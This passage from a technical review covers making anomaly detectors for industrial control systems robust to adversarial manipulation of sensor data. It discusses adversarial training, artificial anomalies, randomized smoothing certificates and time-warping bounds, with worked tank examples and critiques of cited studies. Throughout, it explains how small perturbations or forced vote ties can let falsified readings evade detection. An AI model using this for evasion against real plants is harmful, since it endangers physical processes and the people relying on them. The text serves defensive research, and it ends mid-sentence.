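| Requirement under changes of 0.1 per channel | Threshold | l2 size needed to evade | l2 size needed for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| Quiet windows stay quiet | 1.3 | 1.56 | 0.75 |
| Alarms stay on | 0.7 | 1.91 | 0.40 |

The last column starts from a residual of zero. No threshold can meet both requirements for every window, because perturbations can move both a normal window with a residual of 1 and an anomalous one with a residual of 1.6 to 1.3. The two terms of the objective therefore conflict for any anomaly with a residual below 1.6. For larger anomalies, a threshold can meet both requirements.

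### What perturbed normal data do to the model

Adversarial training also changes the model's weights, which can matter more than the threshold. Suppose the tank detector has to learn how much to trust the flow meter, so that its residual is a − b − wc with an adjustable weight w. In normal operation the level rises by exactly c, which leaves a residual of (1 − w)c. The worst change of ε per channel then adds ε(2 + w). For w between 0 and 1, the inner maximum is

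(1 − w)|c| + ε(2 + w)

This expression changes with w at the rate ε − |c|. If the net inflow is larger than ε, the best weight is still 1. If it is smaller, the best weight is 0 and the detector ignores the flow meter. With a net inflow of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the worst-case residual is 0.3 for w = 1 and 0.25 for w = 0.

The detector with w = 0 is more robust by the measure used in training, but it no longer uses the physical relation between inflow and level. If the flow meter reports an inflow of 3 while the level stays constant, the original detector computes a residual of −3 and raises an alarm, while the retrained one computes a residual of zero and does not. Training with a large ε can remove the weakest relations in the data first, and these may be the ones that a subtle attack violates.

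For an autoencoder f, the result also depends on the output that the developer asks for. One option is to minimise the score itself on perturbed normal windows:

‖(x + δ) − f(x + δ)‖²

A network can achieve this by copying its input exactly. Its score is then zero on every window, so no attack can change its decision, but it never raises an alarm.

Another option is to ask for the original window back:

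‖x − f(x + δ)‖²

If this training succeeds, the residual at x + δ is δ and the score is ‖δ‖²/n. The score then measures how far the readings are from normal ones, and an attacker can lower it only by moving them back. In the gradient from the previous section, (2/n)(I − J)ᵀd, the matrix J has little effect in directions that lead away from normal data, so the attacker can no longer lower the score indirectly by changing the network's output.

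This second option avoids enlarging the accepted region around the training data, but it constrains the network only within ε of that data. Real anomalies can lie much further away. The network may happen to reconstruct a distant, physically abnormal window well, and an attacker can then steer the detector's input toward that window.

### Artificial anomalies near normal data

A developer without recorded attacks can construct stand-ins for them. DROCC, or Deep Robust One-Class Classification, which Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed in 2020, does this during training. For each normal window x, it searches a shell of points between a distance r and a somewhat larger distance γr from x. Within the shell, gradient steps look for the point that the current model rates as most normal. Training then lowers the score at x and raises it at that point:

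ℓ(s(x)) + μ · max over r ≤ ‖δ‖ ≤ γr of ℓ(−s(x + δ))

The constant μ sets the weight of the artificial anomalies. "Robust" in the name refers mainly to resisting a failure of one-class networks, which can learn to map every input to the same output. The procedure still has the min-max form and supplies the term that Erba and colleagues considered impossible to train.

DROCC trains the detector to give high anomaly scores to points around the normal data, starting at a distance r. A window needs a low score to evade detection, so a smaller r forces the attacker to keep the readings closer to normal. If r is too large, the detector can miss small anomalies within that distance, but if it is too small, some normal operation gets high scores and raises false alarms.

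Distance alone is a poor guide to what is abnormal in a plant. Starting from a normal tank window, the change (0.71, 0.71, 0) has an l2 norm of 1 but leaves the residual at zero, because it describes the same tank with more water. A search for the most normal-looking point in a shell of radius 1 will move toward windows like this one, and training will then treat them as anomalies. DROCC's formal definition reduces the problem by excluding points within r of any other training window, but checking every window takes a lot of computation, and the practical algorithm checks only the one it started from. A builder could instead search only among changes that break a known physical relation, but someone would have to write that relation down.

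### Constraining the latent code

An autoencoder's encoder compresses a window of readings into the latent code z, a short list of numbers held in the narrow middle layer, and its decoder g reconstructs the window from z. An attacker can exploit the encoder by finding a small change to the readings that moves z to where the reconstruction happens to match the window.

In *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact* (2020), Goodge, Hooi and colleagues proposed adjusting the encoder's code by gradient descent while the detector is running, to reduce ‖x − g(z)‖². If the descent finds the best code, the score depends only on how far the window lies from the nearest window the decoder can produce, and no longer on the encoder.

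The correction lowers the scores of normal and anomalous windows alike. It helps if normal scores fall further, so that the builder can lower the threshold, and it hurts if the decoder can also produce anomalous windows, because the descent will then find them. Lo, Oza and Patel addressed this weakness in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, a 2022 paper on images. They restrict the code to the main directions in which the codes of normal data vary. In its simplest form, with μ for the mean code and the columns of U for these directions, the restriction replaces z by

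μ + UUᵀ(z − μ)

This removes the part of a perturbation outside the normal directions but leaves the part within them. Rare but legitimate operation can also fall outside these directions, which raises its anomaly score.

The tank example shows an upper limit on what any of these methods can achieve. A decoder that maps the code (b, c) to the window (b + c, b, c) produces exactly the windows with a residual of zero. The anomalous window, with a residual of 4, is 4/√3 ≈ 2.31 from the nearest of them, so an attacker can satisfy the water balance with a change of that size. If the detector accepts every window that satisfies the balance, better training could raise the evading distance from 1.73 to at most 2.31. Raising it further requires more information, such as a second level sensor or a limit on how fast the level can change.

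### Training on recorded and generated attacks

Researchers have mostly made up for the lack of anomalies by using attacks already carried out or simulated. Jia and colleagues left the LSTM detector unchanged and trained separate classifiers to tell original SWaT and WADI records from those altered by their own single-step gradient attack. One classifier was a neural network with three layers of 100 units, and the other was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Half of the data were original and half altered, and they used 70% of the total for training.

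This is a second detector next to the first rather than adversarial training of the first. The original score function stays the same, and an attacker has to get past both. The classifiers' accuracy on SWaT depended heavily on the noise in their training data:

| Noise in the training data | Network, tested on sensors 1% | Network, tested on sensors 10% | Forest, tested on sensors 1% | Forest, tested on sensors 10% |
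|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sensors 10% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Sensors 1%, plus actuators | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Sensors 10%, plus actuators | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

Since half of the test records were altered, an accuracy of 0.50 is no better than guessing. The F1 scores in those cases were at or near zero, so the classifiers recognised almost none of the altered records. Training on the weakest noise worked best. On SWaT, the forest trained this way reached 0.99 on all four kinds of noise, while the network fell to 0.78 when the attack combined 1% noise with switched actuators. On WADI, both scored 1.00 throughout.

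These near-perfect scores probably reflect the attack's regularity more than the defence's strength. A single gradient step moves every affected sensor by the same fixed fraction, which a classifier can learn to detect. Jia and colleagues computed the attack from the LSTM's gradients and did not adapt it to the classifiers. An attacker who knew about the classifiers could vary the size of the changes or include the classifier's output in the optimisation.

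The study also gives no separate false-alarm rate for the classifiers. With an accuracy of 0.99 on balanced data, they could flag up to about 2% of the original records. At one reading per second, that would be more than 1,700 false flags a day.

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, trained classifiers on perturbed attacks. They generated these by applying the Jacobian-based saliency map attack to SWaT's attack recording. This method uses a model's derivatives, here those of a small neural network, to find the readings that most affect its decision, then alters them a little at a time until the decision changes. The researchers added the resulting 112,480 samples to 410,400 normal records, trained three kinds of tree-based classifier on the combined data, and tested them on the unaltered attack recording.

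The reported accuracy is 95%, but only about 12% of the recording's rows belong to attacks, so a classifier that never raises an alarm would score 88%. The random forest raised no alarms and so missed all 53,900 attack records. The best classifier, which used gradient boosting, detected 34,060 of them, or 63%, with no false alarms. A single decision tree detected 59% in its best run but only 46 records in its worst.

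The study does not measure resistance to evasion, because the test contained no altered data. It also does not show how well the classifiers recognise new attacks, because Mustafa and colleagues made the training samples by slightly changing the attack recording used in the test, although they stress that the recording itself was not in the training set. The effect of the perturbations is unknown, because no classifier was trained on other attack data for comparison. Even with training samples so close to the test data, the best classifier missed 37% of the attack records, within the range of 14% to 42% that Ozbek and colleagues found for ordinary detectors on SWaT. The result's clearest strength is the absence of false alarms.

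### Attacks on the process as training data

A simulator can produce new attacks as the detector improves. Hu, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) built Evo-Defender around this idea in *Developing a Strong CPS Defender*. They used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant, and a workstation with a real robotic arm.

Each training round begins with a search for an attack. A model of the process predicts the effects of candidate manipulations, and the search favours those that bring the process close to a safety limit and differ from earlier attacks. The researchers then run the chosen attack on the simulator or the workstation. If the detector misses it or raises a false alarm, the misclassified data go into the next round. Each round also includes a small set of representative old examples to keep the detector from forgetting earlier attacks.

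Evo-Defender alternates between attack and retraining, which resembles the min-max objective, but its inner search covers physical manipulations rather than small changes to the reported data. The search does not use the detector's score or gradients. The detector affects the training set only afterwards, when its mistakes determine which data are kept. Evo-Defender therefore broadens the range of anomalies the detector recognises, but does not necessarily make any of them harder to conceal.

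In the tests, the detector recognised 89 of 103 successful attacks on the chemical process and 38 of 44 on the robotic arm. Its overall accuracy was 92.03% on the chemical process and 89.59% on the robotic arm. On the chemical process, its false-positive rate was a third of the best competing method's. The test attacks were new, but they came from the same generator as the training attacks, and none was adapted to evade the trained detector.

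Hu and colleagues also trained the detector to ignore sensor drift. For the chemical process, they shifted up to ten sensors or actuators per run by as much as four standard deviations and labelled the data as normal if the plant kept running. This is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but like the higher threshold in the tank example, it may let an attacker falsify readings by a larger amount without being detected, provided the changes look like tolerated drift. The tests did not measure how much larger.

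### ROAST and the choice of normal data

*ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) changes which normal data the detector learns from. It was developed in healthcare to protect models that predict blood glucose, death in intensive care and sepsis. The detector screens the patient's measurements before they reach the prediction model.

The method attacks every patient's data, measures how much the attack changes the data, and sorts the patients into more vulnerable and less vulnerable groups. The detector then trains only on the less vulnerable group, using both original and attacked records. Training on normal data from fewer, more regular patients narrows the region that the detector accepts. Including the unlabeled attacked records widens that region again, which is meant to limit false alarms.

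ROAST raised recall against a gradient-free attack by an average of 16.2% compared with training on all patients' normal data. One of the nine combinations of dataset and detector, a one-class support vector machine on intensive-care data, improved by 89.8% and accounts for about ten of those 16.2 points. The average gain against a single-step gradient attack was 3.93%. Recall against projected gradient descent was 0.62, slightly below the 0.65 for detectors trained on original and attacked records from all patients.

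Precision mostly held up, with one large drop from 0.60 to 0.39 for a nearest-neighbour detector under the single-step attack. The settings for most of the detectors were also unusual, placing about half of the training data on the anomalous side of the threshold. A plant detector with its threshold at the 99.5th percentile would operate under very different conditions.

All the attacks aimed to mislead the prediction model, and the gradient attacks used that model's gradients. None was adapted to the detector. Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who also minimised the anomaly score could lower recall further.

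Applying the idea to a plant would mean selecting something like operating modes instead of patients. If the builder leaves a mode out of training because an attack affects it strongly, the detector might raise alarms whenever the plant enters that mode, even though it is part of normal operation. In the ROAST experiments, recall was similar for both groups of patients, but that does not settle whether a detector trained this way on industrial data would raise such alarms.

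### Choices for a builder

The perturbation limit ε should differ between channels. A change of 0.1 may be ordinary noise for one sensor but larger than the whole useful signal of another, and training with that limit can teach the model to ignore the second sensor. Training perturbations should also obey the same restrictions as those in an evasion test, including valid actuator states and the controllers' rules, so that the model does not use capacity on inputs that would always be rejected.

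Recorded attacks are the most realistic source of anomalies, but they are few. If a builder uses them, each attack should go entirely into training or entirely into testing, because a random split can put parts of the same attack in both. A good simulator, where one exists, can supply more variety. Artificial anomalies require neither recorded attacks nor a simulator, but someone has to check that they do not represent legitimate operation. Training on a perturbed anomaly helps the detector learn to resist evasion only if the perturbation lowers the current detector's score. The perturbations therefore have to be regenerated as the weights change, and none of the four studies uses gradients to do this.

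Generating attacks can take longer than training. Jia and colleagues needed four to six hours on a laptop to alter four days of SWaT data once. In ROAST's glucose experiment, simulating the attacks took about 25 minutes per patient, or five hours for all twelve. Training the support vector machine on fewer patients then saved about seven and a half minutes each time, so the builder would have to retrain it about forty times to make up for the five hours of simulation.

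Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. The inner search finds harmful changes, but there is no proof that it has found the worst one, and the loss may be low only because the gradients have become useless to the search. Even an exact inner maximum would cover only the training windows and changes up to ε, so it would not provide a certified radius for a new window recorded during an attack.

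## Smoothing the score with random noise

Randomized smoothing provides a certified radius for new windows, and it works with any model because its proof depends only on noise that the defender adds to the data. The detector scores many copies of a window, each with fresh Gaussian noise on every reading, and reports one statistic of those scores. If an attacker changes the window slightly, the distribution of noisy copies still mostly overlaps the original one, so a well-chosen statistic cannot change much.

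### Voting under noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard form of the guarantee for image classifiers. Their smoothed classifier returns the class that the original classifier chooses most often on noisy copies, where each entry receives independent noise with standard deviation σ. Suppose there are two classes, "alarm" and "no alarm", and the winner receives a share p of the votes, with p above one half. Then no change with an l2 size below R can alter the outcome, where

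R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If the share p of noisy copies that raise an alarm is 97.7%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and the radius is twice the noise level. The radius is close to zero when p is only slightly above 50%.

The proof looks for the worst case. A change δ moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. Among all classifiers that give a share p at x, which one loses the most votes in the move? By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result on telling two distributions apart, it is the one whose boundary is a flat plane at right angles to δ. That plane lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from x, and the move uses up ‖δ‖/σ of them, so the share falls to

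Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

The majority answer stays the same as long as this is above one half, which means ‖δ‖ < R. Every other classifier loses at most as many votes as the flat-boundary one, so the bound holds for a network of any size or design, without any analysis of its weights. No larger bound can be derived from p alone, because the flat-boundary classifier changes its answer just beyond R.

### Why the mean gives loose bounds for a score

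A share of votes is a mean of zeros and ones, so the obvious extension to anomaly scores is to average the scores of the noisy copies. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, ran into trouble with this when they certified the coordinates of boxes around objects in images. If all scores lie between l and u and their mean under noise is g, a change of size ε can lower the mean to no less than

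l + (u − l) · Φ( Φ⁻¹((g − l)/(u − l)) − ε/σ )

The bound is useful for a class probability, where l is 0 and u is 1. A reconstruction error has no upper limit, and the bound falls toward l as u grows.

The tank detector from the earlier sections shows how quickly this happens. With a residual of 4 and noise of 0.5 on each channel, the mean score is 4. If the builder caps scores at 100 to make the formula apply, that mean could come from a score of 100 on 4% of the copies and zero on the rest. A change of size 0.5 could then shrink the 4% to 0.3%, and the mean would drop to 0.3, below the threshold of 1. The tank detector's scores aren't distributed this way, but the bound uses only the mean, so it must hold for this case too. With the cap at 100, the certified radius is 0.29, while the true radius is about 1.73. A cap of 10 gives a certified radius of 0.51, and a cap of 1,000 gives 0.22.

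In practice, a few noisy copies of the input can also dominate the mean, because a network can produce enormous errors on copies that look nothing like its training data. A percentile depends on how many copies score above a value, not on how far above it they score.

### The percentile bound

Percentile smoothing replaces the score by h_p(x), the value that a share p of the noisy copies do not exceed. With p = 0.5 this is the median. Chiang and colleagues prove that for every δ with an l2 size below ε,

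h_q(x) ≤ h_p(x + δ) ≤ h_q′(x)

with q = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and q′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).

For the median and a change as large as the noise level, q is 0.159 and q′ is 0.841, so the new median must lie between the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles of the detector's scores on the unchanged window. This bound does not require the score to have an upper limit.

The proof of the lower bound turns the score back into votes. For any level t just below h_q(x), each copy gets a 1 if its score is at or below t, and a 0 otherwise. At most a share q of the copies get a 1. By the result on votes, the change can raise that share to at most p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ε/σ), so the new percentile h_p(x + δ) cannot be lower than t. The upper bound follows in the same way.

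In the tank example, the noise on three channels gives the residual a standard deviation of √3 · 0.5, or 0.87. The 15.9th percentile of the anomalous window's score is therefore 4 − 0.87 = 3.13. The worst change of size 0.5 also lowers the residual by 0.87, so the bound is essentially exact. Cohen and colleagues show the same for linear classifiers, where the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary.

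The median is above the threshold when more than half of the copies are, so for a fixed threshold, median smoothing and a majority vote give the same decision and radius. The percentile form also bounds the score, which lets a builder try other thresholds without scoring new copies. It also allows other values of p, such as p = 0.75, where the detector raises an alarm once a quarter of the copies exceed the threshold. Compared with the median, this adds 0.67σ to the radius of alarms and takes the same amount from windows without an alarm, much as a lower threshold would.

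### A new threshold for the smoothed score

Noise raises the score of a normal window. If the tank's residual is zero, the window's noisy copies have residuals scattered around zero, and the median of their absolute values is 0.58 at a noise level of 0.5. At a noise level of 2 the median is 2.34, so a detector that kept the old threshold of 1 would raise an alarm on every window.

The builder therefore has to compute smoothed scores on held-out normal data and set the threshold at a percentile of those scores. The noise level and number of copies should match those used in operation, since the median score fluctuates more with fewer copies. Conformal prediction, which Yuan and Zhang used to control false alarms, also works on smoothed scores.

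The tank detector's decisions stay the same only if the new threshold is the smoothed score of a window with a residual of 1. That score is 1.02 with noise of 0.5 and 2.44 with noise of 2.

### From noisy copies to a radius

Percentiles of a neural network's score cannot be computed exactly, so the procedure estimates them by sampling and leaves a margin for error. The steps below apply it to the anomalous tank window, with noise of 0.5 and 1,000 copies.

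1. Add noise to get 1,000 copies, and score each one.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a size ε to test and compute q. For ε = 0.5, q is 15.9%.
4. Pick a rank that is low enough to be safe. The number of copies that score at or below the true 15.9th percentile follows a binomial distribution with 1,000 trials and probability 0.159. This number is at least 124 with a probability of 99.9%, so with that confidence the 124th smallest score does not exceed the true percentile.
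5. Compare that score with the threshold. Here it is about 3.0, far above 1.02, so the alarm is certified for changes up to 0.5. The largest ε that passes this test is the certified radius.

When there is only one threshold, a shorter method counts the copies above it, computes a 99.9% lower confidence bound on their true share, and uses that bound as p in R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). For a window that raises no alarm, the method counts the copies at or below the threshold instead.

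The 99.9% confidence level applies to each window separately. A detector that certifies one window per second computes 86,400 radii a day, and on average up to 86 of them could be too large.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all n copies exceed the threshold, the true share could be slightly below 1, and its 99.9% lower bound is 0.001^(1/n). For 1,000 copies this bound is 0.9931, so the radius is at most 2.46 times the noise level.

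| Copies | Ceiling, in multiples of the noise level | Ceiling with noise 0.5 | Typical certified radius for the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20 | 1.60 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 | 1.91 | 1.65 |

With 100,000 copies, the ceiling is above the true radius of 1.73, so only ordinary sampling error keeps the certified radius below the true one. About 29 of the 100,000 noisy copies fall at or below the threshold, and the confidence bound has to allow for somewhat more. Using a hundred times the computation raised the certified radius by about a third.

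### Noise that hides the anomaly

Adding more noise to get a larger radius is counterproductive for the tank detector, even though the ceiling on the radius is a multiple of the noise level.

| | Noise 0.5 | Noise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed score, residual 0 | 0.58 | 2.34 |
| Smoothed score, residual 1 (new threshold) | 1.02 | 2.44 |
| Smoothed score, residual 4 | 4.00 | 4.09 |
| Certified radius of the alarm at residual 4 | 1.72 | 1.08 |
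| Certified radius of the quiet window at residual 0 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

These radii assume unlimited copies. With noise of 2, the scores for residuals of 0 and 1 are only 0.10 apart, and a median from 1,000 copies has a standard error of about 0.09, so the detector can hardly tell these two windows apart. The certified radius of the clear anomaly also shrinks, because more of its noisy copies now look normal. The true evading distance is 1.73 in both columns, so the bound has become looser. This happens because the noise now often pushes the residual past zero, and the absolute value makes it positive again.

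Averaging over many channels makes this worse. One of Erba and colleagues' detectors uses a mean squared residual over 82 channels. If the network reconstructs the true values despite the noise, noise of 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the score of every copy, with a spread of about 0.04 between copies. A single channel with a residual of 1, which is the sensor's entire range when channels are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, adds only 0.012. Lowering the threshold to the smoothed score of a normal window would cause constant false alarms, and even then only about 62% of the anomalous window's copies would exceed it, giving a certified radius of 0.15.

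A network trained on clean data may do even worse, because its training included no inputs this noisy. A one-minute SWaT window has 3,060 entries, so noise of 0.5 moves each copy about 28 units from the original in l2 distance, while 1,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 1.23. Cohen and colleagues addressed this by training their classifiers on noisy images. Accuracy still fell as the noise increased. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy on unaltered images was 67% with noise of 0.25, 57% with 0.5 and 44% with 1.

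### Removing the noise before scoring

Instead of being retrained, the detector can add the noise and then pass each copy through a denoiser, a separate model that estimates the noise-free window, before scoring it. The guarantee still holds because the proof assumes nothing about the function that processes the noisy copies, so the denoiser and the original score can be treated as one function. If the denoiser works badly, the percentiles spread out and the radius shrinks, but the certificate remains valid.

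The noise has to be added before the denoiser runs. Otherwise the certificate would cover changes to the denoiser's output, where a small change in the reported data might become a large one. Every reported value that affects the score must also have noise added first. An autoencoder therefore has to compare its reconstruction with the noisy copy, or with something computed from it, because comparing it with the original window would let the attacker's change into the score directly. A CUSUM score raises a similar problem because it carries over sums from earlier readings. To certify it, the builder could restart the sum in each window or include the whole history in the noisy input.

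The denoiser greatly improved precision in Chiang and colleagues' experiments. They smoothed YOLOv3, an object detector, without retraining it, using noise of 0.25 and 2,000 copies per image. Before smoothing, its average precision, a combined measure of precision and recall, was 48.7%. In their best arrangement, smoothing reduced this to 32.0% with the denoiser and 9.5% without it. Certified average precision, which counts only detections that survive every change of size up to 0.36, was 4.2% with the denoiser and 0.4% without it. The certificate may greatly understate the real robustness, because an attack within that radius reduced recall by only 1.1%. But the attack may also have been weak, because it took 20 steps and estimated gradients from five noisy copies.

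In anomaly detection, unlike in object detection, a denoiser that has learned to produce clean, normal data may remove the anomaly along with the noise.

### AdvRAD and certified AUC

Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, measured this risk on photographs of manufactured parts. They cleaned the images with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove Gaussian noise step by step, before an existing detector scored them. They reported the AUC, the probability that a random anomalous image scores higher than a random normal one, as a percentage. On unaltered images, the average AUC was 93.2 with light cleaning but fell to 63.0 with the heaviest cleaning, because the model had repaired the defects. Under attack, the AUC never exceeded 53.2 at any cleaning strength, close to the 50 expected from random guessing.

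Their own method, AdvRAD, adds noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model trained on normal images, and uses the difference between input and output as the anomaly score. The model erases both the defect and the attacker's perturbation, so a defective image still gets a high score. AdvRAD's AUC was 93.9 on unaltered images and 81.1 under a gradient attack that changed each pixel by up to 2/255. The other detectors had AUCs between 0 and 2.3 under the same attack.

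To get a guarantee, Cao and colleagues smooth AdvRAD with further Gaussian noise. A certified radius depends on the threshold, so they define certified AUC, which covers all thresholds. For each threshold, they compute the true-positive and false-positive rates from the decisions and their certified radii, so a detection whose radius is too small doesn't count. The area under the resulting curve is the certified AUC at that radius. Two of the four image categories they tested show how much the right noise level varies:

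| Images | Noise | Radius 0 | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.0625 | 99.9 | 95.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottle | 0.125 | 99.9 | 97.8 | 92.0 | 0 |
| Bottle | 0.25 | 66.5 | 47.3 | 28.8 | 12.4 |
| Grid | 0.0625 | 100 | 99.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Grid | 0.125 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 0 |
| Grid | 0.25 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 98.2 |

Noise of 0.25 ruins detection on bottles but barely affects it on grids, so someone building a detector can't reuse a noise level chosen for another dataset. By the same logic, a plant may need different noise levels for different sensors or kinds of anomaly.

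The sudden zeros are probably due more to the number of noisy copies than to AdvRAD. They begin at a radius of 1.6 times the noise level in all four categories. At 99.9% confidence, certifying that radius takes at least 123 copies, even if every copy agrees. The paper does not report how many it used, but fewer than 123 would produce this pattern, in which case more copies might certify larger radii.

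The paper's theorem also needs a correction. It assumes that more than half of the noisy copies score above the threshold, and wrongly concludes that their mean score does too. For example, if 60% of the copies score 1.1 and the rest score 0, most exceed a threshold of 1 but the mean is 0.66. The assumption supports a claim about the median or a majority vote, so a builder should base the alarm on one of those.

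### Results on time series

Certified results on images say little about sensor data, where a reading's meaning depends on the readings before it. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, applied median smoothing with a denoising step to three time-series detectors, using windows of 50 steps and 1,000 noisy copies. They then convert the l2 radius into a certificate for time shifts, the subject of the next section. Their detection results show what the noise costs. For COUTA, a one-class model, the F1 scores were:

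| Dataset | No smoothing | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAP (spacecraft) | 0.794 | 0.956 | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.913 |
| MSL (spacecraft) | 0.911 | 0.841 | 0.706 | 0.830 | 0.739 |
| SMD (servers) | 0.675 | 0.504 | 0.624 | 0.673 | 0.315 |
| NIPS-TS-WATER | 0.515 | 0.515 | 0.598 | 0.555 | 0.462 |

Moderate noise sometimes improves detection, but in each row the F1 score falls when the noise rises from 1 to 2. Smaller differences mean little, because the undefended model's F1 on SMD was 0.675 in one of the paper's experiments and 0.575 in another. Point adjustment also inflates the scores, because it counts a whole anomaly as detected if the model flags a single step inside it.

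A detector can have a high certification rate and still be useless. On a dataset of credit-card transactions, smoothing with noise of 0.5 reduced COUTA's F1 from 0.192 to 0.003, yet 99.86% of the windows had a certified radius above zero. Noise strong enough to mask the data makes the detector's decisions very stable, even when they are wrong. Certified recall at a stated false-alarm rate is therefore a better primary measure of a certified detector than the share of certified windows.

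Neither Liu and colleagues nor AdvRAD used SWaT, WADI, BATADAL or HAI, another public dataset from an industrial testbed. The water data are the closest to these datasets. Smoothing with noise of 0.5 reduced the F1 of TimesNet, a second detector, from 0.778 to 0.550 on the water data.

### The cost of many evaluations

Smoothing multiplies the computation per window by the number of noisy copies. Whether the detector can keep up depends on the sampling interval, which is one second for SWaT and one hour for BATADAL.

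Cohen and colleagues certified a small image in 15 seconds by running 100,000 noisy copies through a 110-layer network on one 2018-era graphics card, a rate of about 6,700 copies per second. At that rate, scoring 1,000 copies takes 0.15 seconds, which fits easily between two SWaT readings, but scoring 10,000 takes 1.5 seconds, which is too long. Many plant detectors are much smaller than that network and would run faster if the hardware can process the copies in batches. An industrial computer that scores them one at a time, at a few milliseconds each, would need several seconds for 1,000.

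Diffusion models are slower. AdvRAD took 0.5 seconds per image with single-step denoising on an older graphics card, so 1,000 noisy copies would take over eight minutes. That is too slow for SWaT but fast enough for BATADAL's hourly readings. Denoising in a hundred steps took 46 seconds per image, so 1,000 copies would take nearly 13 hours.

A live detector needs only the smoothed decision, not a certificate for every window, and Cohen and colleagues used as few as 100 noisy copies for that decision. With 100 copies, the vote was too close to decide for 12% of their ImageNet images, compared with 4% for 1,000 copies and 1% for 10,000. They warn that an attacker can force such ties with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius. A plant detector should therefore treat an undecided window as an alarm, or draw more copies until the vote is clear, because otherwise an attacker can evade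 it by forcing a tie.

The radii can then come from an offline test. Certifying all 449,920 rows of SWaT's attack recording with 1,000 copies each takes 450 million evaluations, about 19 hours at the rate above. With 10,000 copies it takes nearly eight days, so it makes sense to certify a sample of the windows first and use 10,000 copies only for alarms whose radius is close to the ceiling.

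## Extending the guarantee to shifts and stretches in time

L2 distance compares two windows reading by reading at matching times, so a record that arrives slightly late can count as a large change even though every value in it is genuine. Suppose a pump's channel shows 0 for off and 1 for on, and the pump starts in the middle of a 50-step window. If the start is reported four steps late, four entries differ by 1, and the l2 distance is √4 = 2. With noise of 0.5 and 1,000 noisy copies, randomized smoothing certifies a radius of at most 1.23, which is too small to cover this delay.

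The same delay produces a much smaller perturbation on a slow channel. If a tank level rises by 0.01 per step, the delay changes each reading in the window by 0.04, which gives a perturbation with an l2 norm of 0.28.

At NeurIPS 2025, Liu and colleagues presented a method that certifies decisions under a distance that tolerates such shifts. The method keeps the smoothed detector and converts its l2 radius into one for the new distance.

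### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares two series after stretching them in time so that they match as well as possible. A warping path is a list of pairs (i, j), each matching step i of one series with step j of the other. It starts at both first steps, ends at both last steps, never goes back in time, and leaves no step without a partner. The DTW distance is the smallest total difference that any path achieves:

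DTW(x, y) = min over paths of √( Σ (xᵢ − yⱼ)² )

Lemire (2008), in *Faster Retrieval with a Two-Pass Dynamic-Time-Warping Lower Bound*, gives the example of the series 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0. They differ only at the third step, so their l2 distance is 1. Repeating the last 0 of the first series and the 1 of the second turns both into 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, so their DTW distance is zero.

The path that matches every step with itself is always among the candidates, so the DTW distance never exceeds the l2 distance. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, prove that a DTW bound allows an attacker every change that an l2 bound of the same size allows, and more. A DTW certificate is therefore stronger than an l2 certificate of the same radius.

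Most users limit how far a path can stray by matching steps i and j only if they are at most w steps apart. One reason, according to *Elastic bands across the path* (2018), is to prevent pathological warping. Liu and colleagues set this warping window to w = 4, which would mean four seconds on SWaT and four hours on the hourly BATADAL files. The pump report is then at a DTW distance of 0 from the original if it comes four steps late, and 1 if it comes five steps late.

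With several channels, DTW matches all the readings at one step with all the readings at another, so the channels stretch together. Suppose a flow meter jumps from 0 to 1 when the pump starts. If the pump status and the flow reading both arrive four steps late, the DTW distance is still zero. If only the flow reading is late, four steps show the pump running without flow, which never happens in the original window. The DTW distance is then 2, the same as the l2 distance.

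### The Keogh envelope

A certificate has to cover every altered window x′ within the radius, so a simple lower bound on DTW is easier to work with than DTW itself. The Keogh bound, which Liu and colleagues use, starts from Uᵢ and Lᵢ, the highest and lowest values of x within w steps of each step i. The strip between them is called the envelope.

A permitted path can match x′ᵢ only with values inside the strip. If x′ᵢ lies 0.3 above Uᵢ, it is at least 0.3 away from every value it can be matched with. The square root of the sum of these squared excesses over all steps is LB(x, x′), a lower bound on the DTW distance. *Exact Indexing of Time Series under Dynamic Time Warping* (2020) states that this bound holds only if every path stays within the warping window, so the certificate also requires the window.

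### From an l2 radius to a DTW radius

Suppose percentile smoothing certifies that the decision for a window x cannot change within an l2 radius of r. Liu and colleagues look for a DTW distance e such that every window within e of x also lies within that radius. This holds if every window outside the l2 ball has a Keogh bound of at least e, because the Keogh bound never exceeds the DTW distance.

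An attacker can move readings around inside the envelope without raising the Keogh bound at all. The room at step i is the slack

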